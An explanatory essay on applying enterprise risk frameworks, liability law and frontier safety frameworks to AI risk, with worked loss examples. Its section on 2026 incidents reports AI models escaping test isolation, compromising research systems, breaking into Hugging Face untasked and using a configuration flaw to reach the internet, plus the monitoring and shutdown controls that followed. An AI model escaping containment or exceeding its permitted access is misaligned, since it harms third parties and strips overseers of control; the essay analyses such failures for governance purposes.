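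As an invented example, suppose recorded AI losses average $10 million a year. Writers produce 20 scenarios, and underwriters judge that each would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $1 billion. Each scenario adds $1 million to the expected annual loss, bringing the estimate to $30 million. If the underwriters' frequencies are ten times too high, the correct figure is $12 million, and if they are ten times too low, it is $210 million. Adding another 20 similar scenarios would raise the estimate to $50 million even if the actual risk had not increased.

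Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that an analyst who ignores imagined events will underestimate risk compared with one who includes them. But the basic proof uses the underwriters' estimates as its standard. When the researchers allow for errors in the estimated losses, they assume the errors average out to zero. They concede that, without an actual disaster, "there is no reality check". They also consider overly anxious underwriters, whose estimates could lead a regulator to ban a technology unnecessarily.

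The procedure therefore solves only part of the problem. It identifies hazards that nobody had listed, so an organisation can plan for them. But without data their frequency is still a guess, and the total still leaves out events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have been through the exercise may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed.

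### The argument over rough numbers

Supporters of quantification argue that even a rough number can make clear an assumption that words leave vague. Two experts may agree that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware while one expects a 20% rise and the other a tenfold one. Once they write down a figure for each step, they can see where they disagree. They can also check a numerical estimate against later losses. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and losses barely change, its makers have a reason to revise it.

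Regulators can also use numerical estimates to set limits on harm. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI regulators could set a similar limit on expected damage, but they could enforce it only if they trusted the estimates. The nine cyber scenarios do not add up to the total risk from AI, or even to total cyber risk.

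Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when decision-makers use them to compare fields or divide a budget. They list unsettled questions, including how far to rely on capability tests, how to combine them with incident reports and usage data, and when expert judgement is good enough. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI is an author of all three papers, so their paper is not a hostile review of the SaferAI work.

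Murray and colleagues suggest using their results to set priorities, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the *Reactor Safety Study*'s method for ranking weaknesses after rejecting its overall risk estimate. But the simulated experts' narrow ranges lowered the estimates for some scenarios much more than for others, so the ranking of scenarios is also doubtful.

A rough estimate can still be enough for some decisions. Suppose one group of experts estimates the yearly damage from an attack at $40 million, another estimates it at $400 million, and a safeguard would halve it. The safeguard is worth buying on either estimate if it costs $10 million a year, but if it costs $100 million a year, the decision depends on which group is right.

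Some of these disagreements are testable. One of the SaferAI models predicts that each gang will carry out many more ransomware attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, an increase large enough for the firms that track such gangs to notice. Murray and colleagues also want to publish predictions before experiments that compare attackers with and without AI. The experiments would give clearer results than tracking real-world attacks, which also change for reasons other than improvements in AI.

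## Losses to the firm and harm to everyone else

Enterprise risk frameworks measure losses to the firm, but the harm a firm does to other people can be many times larger. SaferAI's cyber models include damage to anyone the attackers hit. The company that developed the AI the attackers used would count none of that damage in its own risk framework unless some of the cost fell on the company.

### What a loss record leaves out

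Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly refuses 10,000 mortgage applicants, and each pays €3,000 more for a loan elsewhere. Together they lose €30 million. If 100 of them complain and the bank refunds their extra costs, it records a loss of €300,000, or 1% of the harm. If none of them finds out that the refusal was wrong, the bank records no loss.

Under the Basel Committee's rules, a bank's gross loss from an event consists of charges to its own profit and loss account, such as settlements and reserves for claims, plus resulting costs such as legal fees and repairs. The Committee includes legal risk in operational risk but excludes reputational risk, so the income a bank loses when customers leave after a scandal does not count. This is a reasonable way to set capital requirements, but it does not measure how much harm the bank does to others.

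ISO draws a similar boundary in more general terms. It defines a consequence as the outcome of an event that affects the organisation's objectives, so the refused applicants count only if fair lending is one of the bank's objectives. An organisation can choose any objectives, and ISO's definition of a stakeholder includes anyone a decision can affect. A firm can therefore choose whether its framework covers harm to the public. ISO is now reviewing a draft of the guideline's third edition, and its risk management committee has a separate working group on "societal risk management".

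### The judgment-proof problem

Lawsuits can turn harm to others into a loss for the firm, but only up to what the firm can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that an injurer treats any liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to its assets. If a firm's activity has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, the expected harm is $500 million a year. If the firm has only $5 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $50 million a year.

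The firm therefore has too little reason to take care. Society would want it to choose the level of spending, x, that minimises

x + p(x) × L,

where p(x) is the chance of the accident and L is the harm. In the simplest case, a firm with assets A minimises x + p(x) × A instead. The table adds some invented safeguards to the example.

| Yearly spending on safeguards | Chance of the accident | Spending plus expected harm | Spending plus the firm's expected loss |
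|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $500m | $50m |
| $20m | 0.5% | $270m | $45m |
| $60m | 0.3% | $210m | $75m |

Society would be best off if the firm spent $60 million, but the firm does best by spending $20 million. The firm may also continue an activity that it should give up. If the business earns $100 million a year before these costs, the firm gains $55 million while society as a whole loses $170 million.

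The table assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care, because a firm that takes proper care isn't liable. With $10 billion to lose, the firm would still spend only $20 million under strict liability, but under negligence it would spend $60 million to avoid a combined cost of $70 million. With $5 billion to lose, it would spend $20 million under either rule. The negligence rule requires a court to decide what proper care was, which is difficult with a new technology.

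Such a firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Without safeguards, a fair premium for $50 billion of cover would be $500 million a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the firm would not bear if it were uninsured.

### Harm that never reaches a court

*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes injurers who lack the money to pay from "disappearing defendants", who could pay but never have to. The distinction matters because compulsory insurance helps the victims of a bankrupt firm but not people who cannot find out who harmed them.

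A man who loses his savings to a phone scam that used a cloned voice may never learn which company's model produced the voice. If AI-written falsehoods make voters trust an election less, no single voter has a loss that a court could easily measure. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell lists the chance that an injurer will escape a lawsuit as one of four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation, along with the injurer's ability to pay, who knows more about the risk, and the cost of administering each system.

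The effects of these gaps multiply. If the victims in the example have only a one-in-five chance of tracing the harm to the firm, its expected loss falls from $50 million to $10 million. If the harm also takes 20 years to appear and the firm has a 5% chance of closing each year, it has only a 36% chance of still existing to be sued. Its expected loss is then about $3.6 million, compared with expected harm of $500 million.

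### How one bank's losses affect the financial system

Part of the harm that banks do to others shows up in share prices. In *Operational Risk is More Systemic than You Think*, Berger, Curti and colleagues (2020) studied 290,872 operational losses at 26 large American bank holding companies between 2002 and 2016, using the same kind of Federal Reserve records as Curti and Migueis.

For each bank and quarter, they combined three market-based measures of the danger a bank poses to the financial system:

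- how much capital it would lack in a crisis;
- how much worse the system's extreme losses become when the bank is in distress;
- how short of capital it is likely to be when the whole system is short.

They then compared each bank's index with its operational losses, allowing for its size, its other risks, lasting differences between banks and changes over time. When a bank's losses (on a logarithmic scale) were one standard deviation higher, its index was a modest 0.14 standard deviations higher. But a loss among the largest 1% relative to the bank's assets went with an increase of about two standard deviations. They found no clear link for smaller losses. The effect came from the banks most important to the system, and it was stronger in the 2008 financial crisis.

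Berger and colleagues describe two groups of channels through which a bank's loss can do harm. The loss directly reduces the value of the bank that suffers it, through the payment itself, lost business and sales of its shares. It can also spill over to similar banks if investors suspect they have the same hidden problem, or if they have lent money to the bank in trouble. Competitors may gain some customers, but probably not enough to offset the spillover. In a later version, the second channel is correlated losses that hit several banks at once, which would be closer to a common cause than to one bank harming another.

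Market measures capture investors' fears as well as actual damage, and a crisis can cause operational losses, so the researchers also predicted each bank's losses from other information, including losses at the rest of the industry. That test works only if other banks' losses affect a bank's index solely through that bank's own losses, which is hard to reconcile with the spillovers they describe. However, *Systemic operational risk* (Kaspereit, Lopatta and colleagues, 2017) also found that large operational losses at European banks had contagious effects on other banks.

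Under the Basel formula, a bank's own losses raise its capital requirement, whether or not they endanger anyone else. Berger and colleagues argue for giving very large losses extra weight, as the Basel Committee's 2016 proposal did.

### Fines for misconduct

Regulators can make a firm pay for harm even when its victims do not sue. In 2018 two American regulators fined Wells Fargo $1 billion for abuses that included charging car-loan customers for insurance they did not need. Such a fine enters the bank's loss record and, where regulators use the internal loss multiplier, raises its required capital for ten years.

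A fine deters misconduct only if it is large enough to make up for the cases that regulators miss. Suppose a sales practice earns a bank $400 million and costs customers $600 million, and regulators have a one-in-four chance of discovering it. If the fine is $600 million, the bank expects to pay $150 million, which leaves an expected profit of $250 million. The fine would have to exceed $1.6 billion to make the practice unprofitable on average.

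Firms are also fined only when they break a rule, so fines don't reflect harm that is legal. Fines may come years after the harm began, as they did with payment protection insurance.

### Strict liability and PG&E's bankruptcy

*Rising from the Ashes* (Inside Energy & Environment, 2019) reports that California holds private utilities strictly liable when their equipment is a substantial cause of fire damage. Under this constitutional doctrine, called inverse condemnation, owners of burned homes do not have to prove that the utility was careless.

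In October 2017, fires burned across Northern California. In November 2018, the Camp Fire killed more than 80 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the owner of the Metcalf substation, faced claims for both. PG&E reported that the wildfire liabilities in its accounts rose from $561 million at the end of 2017 to $14.2 billion a year later. The first figure included nothing for the October 2017 fires, although they had already happened.

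PG&E had far too little insurance. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that its liability cover was about $840 million for the year from August 2017 and $1.4 billion for the next. PG&E estimated that its wildfire liabilities could reach $30 billion, according to Texas Public Radio (2019), and it filed for bankruptcy on 29 January 2019. KQED's *PG&E Files for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy Protection* (2019) put the company's assets at more than $71 billion and its liabilities at about $51 billion, but PG&E said it could not borrow enough cash to keep operating. A firm whose assets exceed its debts can therefore still fail to pay its victims in full, because it cannot quickly sell assets such as a power grid.

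In bankruptcy, PG&E agreed to pay more than $25 billion for wildfire losses. Governments and insurance companies settled entirely for cash, while the Fire Victim Trust, which compensates individual victims, was funded partly with PG&E shares. The trust has awarded victims $19.57 billion and paid $13.96 billion (Fire Victim Trust, 2026). In September 2026, almost eight years after the Camp Fire, its trustee announced a final payment that would bring the total paid to 71.25% of each award.

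California then limited how much of a future fire's cost a utility would have to bear at once. A 2019 law, AB 1054, created a wildfire fund with money from utilities' shareholders and customers. PG&E's *Wildfire-Related Contingencies* reports that the company has claimed from the fund for payments above $1 billion. In August 2026, the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees the fund, was also working on a second account after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. The fund makes victims more likely to be paid, but it weakens shareholders' incentive to prevent fires because customers cover part of the cost.

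### Compulsory cover under the Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to protect the public and to persuade companies to build reactors. The owner of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The law caps liability at the combined total, roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for victims of a larger accident, but it has not set aside money for them.

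After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, far below the limits. Claims from a worse accident could exceed them. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation for Fukushima would cost 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion, excluding decontamination and the work at the plant.

If the firm in the earlier example had to insure the first $16 billion of its $50 billion accident, a fair premium would be $160 million a year. That is more than three times the $50 million a year the firm would otherwise expect to lose, but victims or taxpayers would still bear $340 million a year in expected harm.

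Compulsory insurance can also make a firm less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that it tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe what they do, and less careful when insurers cannot. An insurer can check that a reactor has a backup pump more easily than it can judge how well the operators are trained. Under Price-Anderson, an owner whose reactor fails pays no more per reactor into the shared layer than the other owners do. This gives owners a reason to watch each other, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, has inspected its members' plants since late 1979.

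Congress could not simply copy these amounts for AI, because specialist AI insurers offer far smaller coverage limits. Shavell also considers requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude a small firm that could pay for the harm it is expected to cause, though not for the worst accident.

### Safety rules that do not depend on cost

A regulator can require a safeguard directly, whatever the firm stands to lose. American law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the Commission may not consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate. In March 2012, a year after Fukushima, the Commission used this authority to order reactor owners to prepare for a long loss of power at several reactors at once. Owners bought portable pumps and generators, and could not refuse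 on the grounds that such an accident was too unlikely to justify the expense.

These rules are limited by what the regulator knows, and this one came after the accident that showed the need for it. Shavell also points out that a firm that follows the rules pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it may still do too much of a dangerous activity. He adds that criminal penalties can deter people who have little money to lose, but a court cannot imprison a company. PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire and received a fine of about $3.5 million.

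### Assessments that start from the people harmed

Some newer guidance on AI addresses a system's possible effects on other people before its possible cost to the firm. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, lists harm to people (including individuals, groups and society), organisations and ecosystems. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable uses could affect individuals and society.

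In an impact assessment, the bank in the mortgage example would start with the applicants. Staff would record who could be wrongly refused, how a refusal would harm them, whether they would find out and how they could appeal. Staff would enter harm of up to €30 million even if they expected no complaints. They could do this without a loss history, but they could not learn from the assessment how often the system makes such mistakes.

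The European Union's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory. It defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that have a significant impact on the EU market, either through their reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale as other businesses build on the model. In banking, systemic risk means danger to the financial system, but the EU's definition would cover an AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon even if no bank lost money.

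The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Signatories must assess the risks of cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks.

| Instrument | Whose harm counts | Compulsory | Who first decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
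| NIST framework | People, organisations and ecosystems | No | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Individuals, groups and society | No | The organisation |
| EU AI Act and code | The public and the EU market | The Act, for the most capable models | The developer, under the Commission's supervision |

All three widen the list of harms, but none makes the firm pay for them. A developer that breaks its duties under the AI Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion of turnover, the maximum is €600 million, however much harm its model did. Under the code, the developer sets its own criteria for accepting a risk. It could describe a danger to the public accurately, judge it acceptable and release the model, unless the Commission intervened.

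### Reputation and permission to operate

Executives often argue that protecting the public is already in a firm's interest, because a firm that harms the public will lose customers, staff and eventually its permission to operate. Good evidence supports part of this argument. The economists John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied British enforcement cases against financial firms and other listed companies, and found that the damage to a firm's reputation, measured by its share price, was nearly nine times the fine. Regulators can also impose restrictions that cost more than a fine. From February 2018 until June 2025, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017.

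But Armour and his colleagues found this reputational damage only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, not when it had harmed third parties. This makes sense, since customers have more reason to avoid a firm that might cheat them than one that harms strangers. Many of the people an AI system could harm have no dealings with its developer.

A firm's reputation is also part of what it has to lose. The firm with $5 billion at stake can lose no more than that, even if it loses its licence and every customer, so fear of that outcome gives it no more reason to prevent $50 billion of harm than to prevent $5 billion. Concern for reputation works best at motivating firms to prevent harms that people can trace to them and that are smaller than the firm's value. Managers may also care about the public for its own sake, but that adds an objective the framework does not require.

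Threatening to withdraw a firm's permission to operate is a weak deterrent when the public depends on the firm. A jury convicted PG&E in 2016 of violating pipeline safety rules and obstructing the investigation into a gas explosion that had killed eight people. The company was still on criminal probation when its power line started the Camp Fire. It kept its licence after both disasters because California could not revoke it without finding another company to supply power to about 16 million people. Regulators would face the same difficulty with an AI developer once hospitals, banks and government offices relied on its models.

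## Which parts of an enterprise risk framework can carry AI risk

AI risks fall into three classes by how much of a record they have, which largely determines how well an enterprise risk framework can handle them.

The record of everyday AI failures, such as wrong answers, leaked personal data and fraud with cloned voices, is growing. In February 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the airline's chatbot had misinformed him about a discount. Most such losses are small, and they are becoming common enough for firms to count.

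The record of unauthorised actions by AI agents is short. These are actions that go beyond what the user or developer allowed, such as breaking out of a test environment. Developers disclosed the first serious set of these incidents in 2026.

Catastrophic misuse and loss of control have no record. Nobody has yet used AI to kill thousands of people with a biological weapon, and no AI system has caused a disaster after people lost control of it. The boundary with the previous class is blurred because an agent that escapes from a test may be a small, early case of lost control.

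### Testing each function against each class

The table shows whether a firm has, or could get, what each function needs.

| Function | Everyday failures | Unauthorised actions by agents | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Works, mostly under existing categories | Works for actions someone has seen or imagined | Works only for dangers named in advance |
| Scoring | Works if the record is recent | Works for severity, poorly for frequency | Fails for frequency |
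| Limits | Work as error rates or sums of money | Work as permissions | Work as conditions on what a model can do |
| Ownership | Works | Works if the owner can stop the agent | Works if the owner can stop training |
| Escalation | Works | Works if it takes minutes, not weeks | Works for warnings, may be too late for the event |
| Incident collection | Works | Works if near misses count | Captures only precursors |
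| Independent challenge | Works | Works with access to the agent's logs | Works with access to unreleased models |
| Capital | Works for ordinary losses | Works only as a general reserve | Fails, because the harm could exceed the firm's assets |

Ownership, escalation and independent challenge carry over best to AI risk because they depend more on people with authority than on data. A developer can put someone in charge of preventing biological misuse before any has happened, but that person needs the power to halt a very expensive training run.

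Scoring is the part of the framework that works worst for AI risk. On a register that multiplies likelihood by impact, a catastrophe rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact gets the same score as a trivial daily fault rated 5 and 1, even though the fault's likelihood comes from experience and the catastrophe's is a guess.

A firm can set risk limits without knowing how often losses occur if it changes what it measures. A bank might allow its chatbot to misquote one fee per 10,000 answers, and restrict what an AI agent can read, change or spend. A developer can decide which abilities a model must not have without certain safeguards, even though it cannot tell whether it is meeting a limit on expected deaths per year.

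A firm's capital can absorb losses from an AI agent's mistake, whatever caused it, and firms may need to hold more capital as insurers add AI exclusions to their policies. But capital cannot cover a catastrophe whose victims are mostly outside the firm.

### How frontier safety frameworks work

AI developers manage the most serious risks with frontier safety frameworks, published policies that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities in their models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many developers promised to write one. The developer names a danger, decides which capabilities would let a model create it, and sets out the safeguards such a model would require. It then tests each new model for those capabilities. If a model has them and the safeguards are not ready, the developer is supposed to hold the model back.

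OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyber attacks. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Like grid owners protecting critical substations, OpenAI could require stronger safeguards without estimating how often such attacks would happen.

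However, these thresholds do not measure the risk itself, as Murray and colleagues point out. A model reaches the same threshold whether it is available to 50 vetted security firms or to 100 million people, although the wider release creates far more opportunity for misuse.

The developer also has to name dangers in advance, and it chooses which ones. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Its reason was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. To qualify, a danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, citing OpenAI's earlier Critical threshold of a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their interests.

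The category has since returned in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI published it in May 2026 to show how its practices align with Californian and European requirements, and the European code of practice names harmful manipulation. A hazard that a firm's own criteria removed can therefore return because a regulator lists it.

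### How twelve developers' frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers with established risk management. It uses 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each framework was scored against each criterion on a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%, with a firm commitment scoring higher than a statement that the developer "may consider" something. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

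The four groups counted equally toward the overall score. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which gave it the highest overall score, 34%. OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere was last at 8%. The median was 18%.

Scores for identifying unknown risks were among the lowest. Nine of the twelve developers scored 0% on commitments to do this, and the other three scored at most 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process for finding new categories of risk. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework promised a "dedicated workstream" for this and acknowledged that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete.

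Other results correspond to functions in an enterprise risk framework:

| Function | Best score | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Stating how much risk is acceptable | Meta, 22% | Most below 10% |
| Naming risk owners | Microsoft, 75% | Nine at 25% or below |
| Escalation | NVIDIA, 75% | Five at 10% or below |
| Challenging management's decisions | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Seven at 10% or below |
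| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven at 0% |

No developer stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Developers did better on having a procedure for deciding whether to proceed with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%.

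Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. They suggest that developers could raise their governance scores by copying existing methods, but that good methods for analysing these risks may not exist yet. This fits the function-by-function test, in which ownership and challenge carry over to AI risk more easily than scoring.

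The scores cover developers' written commitments, not their practices. For example, Anthropic described open-ended adversarial testing in 2022 but got no credit for it because its framework did not mention it. A score of 0% for unknown risks also does not mean that a developer never looks for them. Meta and Cohere each scored 50% on a separate criterion about finding new kinds of risk after release.

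The evaluators were not entirely independent. They work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the third-place developer, and the criteria come from an earlier SaferAI proposal. A low score shows that a framework differs from established risk management, which will not concern a developer that considers this the wrong model.

### What later versions changed

Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that accelerated AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The third version replaced this with "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. It also let the company consider how much risk a model added to that already posed by competitors' models. If every developer did this, each could relax its safeguards because another had. Between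 February and August 2025, xAI changed several promises from "would" to "may".

Anthropic released the third version of its policy in February 2026, too late for the evaluation, so its 34% applies to the previous version. The new version removed the commitment to pause unilaterally if safeguards were inadequate. Unlike the other two companies, Anthropic published detailed reasons for the change.

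In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argued that the test of the new version would be whether it made the company's emergency safeguards permanent.

### The 2026 incidents as a test

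In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyber attacks, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks to see their full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target it.

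Before the incident, OpenAI had already made cyber attacks one of its tracked risk areas, and its framework listed the danger of models undermining safeguards. The incident was therefore mostly a failure of controls for a known hazard, like Citigroup's mistyped order. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped.

The incident also exposed a weakness in using capability thresholds. A developer has to test a model to find out which threshold it has reached, so it may run the most dangerous tests before the matching safeguards are in place. One remedy is to run each test under the safeguards for the next threshold.

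Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. The disclosure thus helped Anthropic discover its own incident. Other banks had no such account to learn from after the theft from Banco del Austro.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The Next Web reported that the new monitoring required about 20% more computing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how, by November, the company was training its frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It also tested its barriers by having its strongest models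 continually try to break out.

The first changes were not enough. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training used a configuration flaw to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

A loss record would capture little of this. The disclosures describe breached systems and failed safeguards, not large financial losses. If a similar incident cost the bank in the earlier example €5 million in repairs, investigators and legal fees, its €1.23 billion capital requirement would rise by about €3 million. The Basel rules exclude lost income and spending on improvements after an event, so the paused training and extra monitoring would add nothing to the recorded loss. Yet the incident showed that OpenAI could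 not rely on isolation alone to contain its models, which matters far more than a €5 million loss.

The recorded loss may still grow. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". As with payment protection insurance, most of the cost could be recorded long after the event.

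The incidents also raised questions about who owns these risks and who can challenge the developer. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. With a clear ownership structure, outsiders could check who was responsible without relying on either account.

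In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its models and staff. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. It is also weaker than bank supervision, because the developer negotiates the terms of its own examination.

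### What incident databases can show

Public databases collect AI failures from many firms. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor both rely heavily on news reports. They can't show how often AI fails, because they lack a count of exposure, meaning how much people used the systems. In simplified form,

reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported.

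Suppose a database gains 100 incidents one year and 200 the next. Several explanations fit.

| What changed | Uses | Share reported | Incidents per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI became more dangerous | Same | Same | Doubled |
| AI became safer, but people used it more | Five times as many | Same | Fell by 60% |
| Journalists noticed more failures | Same | Doubled | Same |

Comparing types of incident does not solve the problem, because some types are more likely to be reported than others. An AI imitation of a celebrity is more newsworthy than a wrongly refused loan, and the person refused the loan may not know that AI was involved.

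The 80 incidents in California's lawsuit have the same limitation. Nobody can turn them into a rate without knowing how many times OpenAI ran its agents and how closely it watched them. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, so it may find more incidents even if its models behave better.

A database can still show that a failure is possible and describe how it happened. It is almost the reverse of ORX's pooled bank data, which give loss amounts but don't describe what happened. For each incident, a firm can ask which of its own controls would have stopped it and check whether its risk list includes that kind of failure.

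A developer could estimate incident rates from its own logs. If monitors found three unauthorised actions in a million comparable agent runs, the estimate would be three per million, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.8. At 10 million runs a year, the developer would expect about 30 such actions, or more if the monitors miss some. The estimate might not apply to the next model, but the developer could use it as a baseline for comparison.

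### Adapt the framework, replace it or use it for discipline

Stelling and colleagues want developers to adapt established risk management. Each developer would state a risk tolerance, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage, and show that its safeguards keep the risk below that level. They argue that an explicit tolerance lets outsiders see when a developer weakens its standards. They also want the people who assess risks to be independent of those who profit from a release, because competition will put pressure on both groups.

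Critics of this approach can point out that aviation and nuclear power learned partly from accidents, while Stelling and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some AI accidents may be too large to learn from. Ziosi and colleagues add that most existing risk management standards for AI predate general-purpose models. They distinguish three kinds of problem: poor implementation, lack of expert consensus, and conflict between AI and the established framework. Copying good practice from banks can fix poor implementation but not the other two.

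OpenAI comes closest to the view that capability thresholds and safety cases should replace estimates based on past losses. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from OpenAI, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The strongest argument for this approach is that the developer must show the system is safe before anyone is hurt, whereas under a loss-based approach a lack of accidents can look like safety.

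Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed shared limits on capability that developers could cross only after proving their safeguards are adequate. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published.

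A persuasive safety case can also leave out the hazard that matters. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It still uses the older approach in its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers risk identification, risk acceptance, responsibilities and incident response, much as a bank's framework would.

The remaining position is to use enterprise risk management only for organisational discipline. A developer would name owners, practise for emergencies, record incidents and report to its board, but would not claim to have measured the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic has moved towards part of this view by dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues report the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. If reaching a threshold automatically stops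 a project, staff have a reason to conclude that the model has not reached it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a partial precedent when it kept the *Reactor Safety Study*'s method but not its overall estimate.

The main objection is that discipline without a firm limit may not stop anything, since a company can hold every meeting, complete every report and still release the model. OpenAI's recent conduct is some evidence against this, because it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But it did so after incidents that had drawn worldwide attention, and the decision to resume was its own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order reactors to shut down whether or not their owners agreed.
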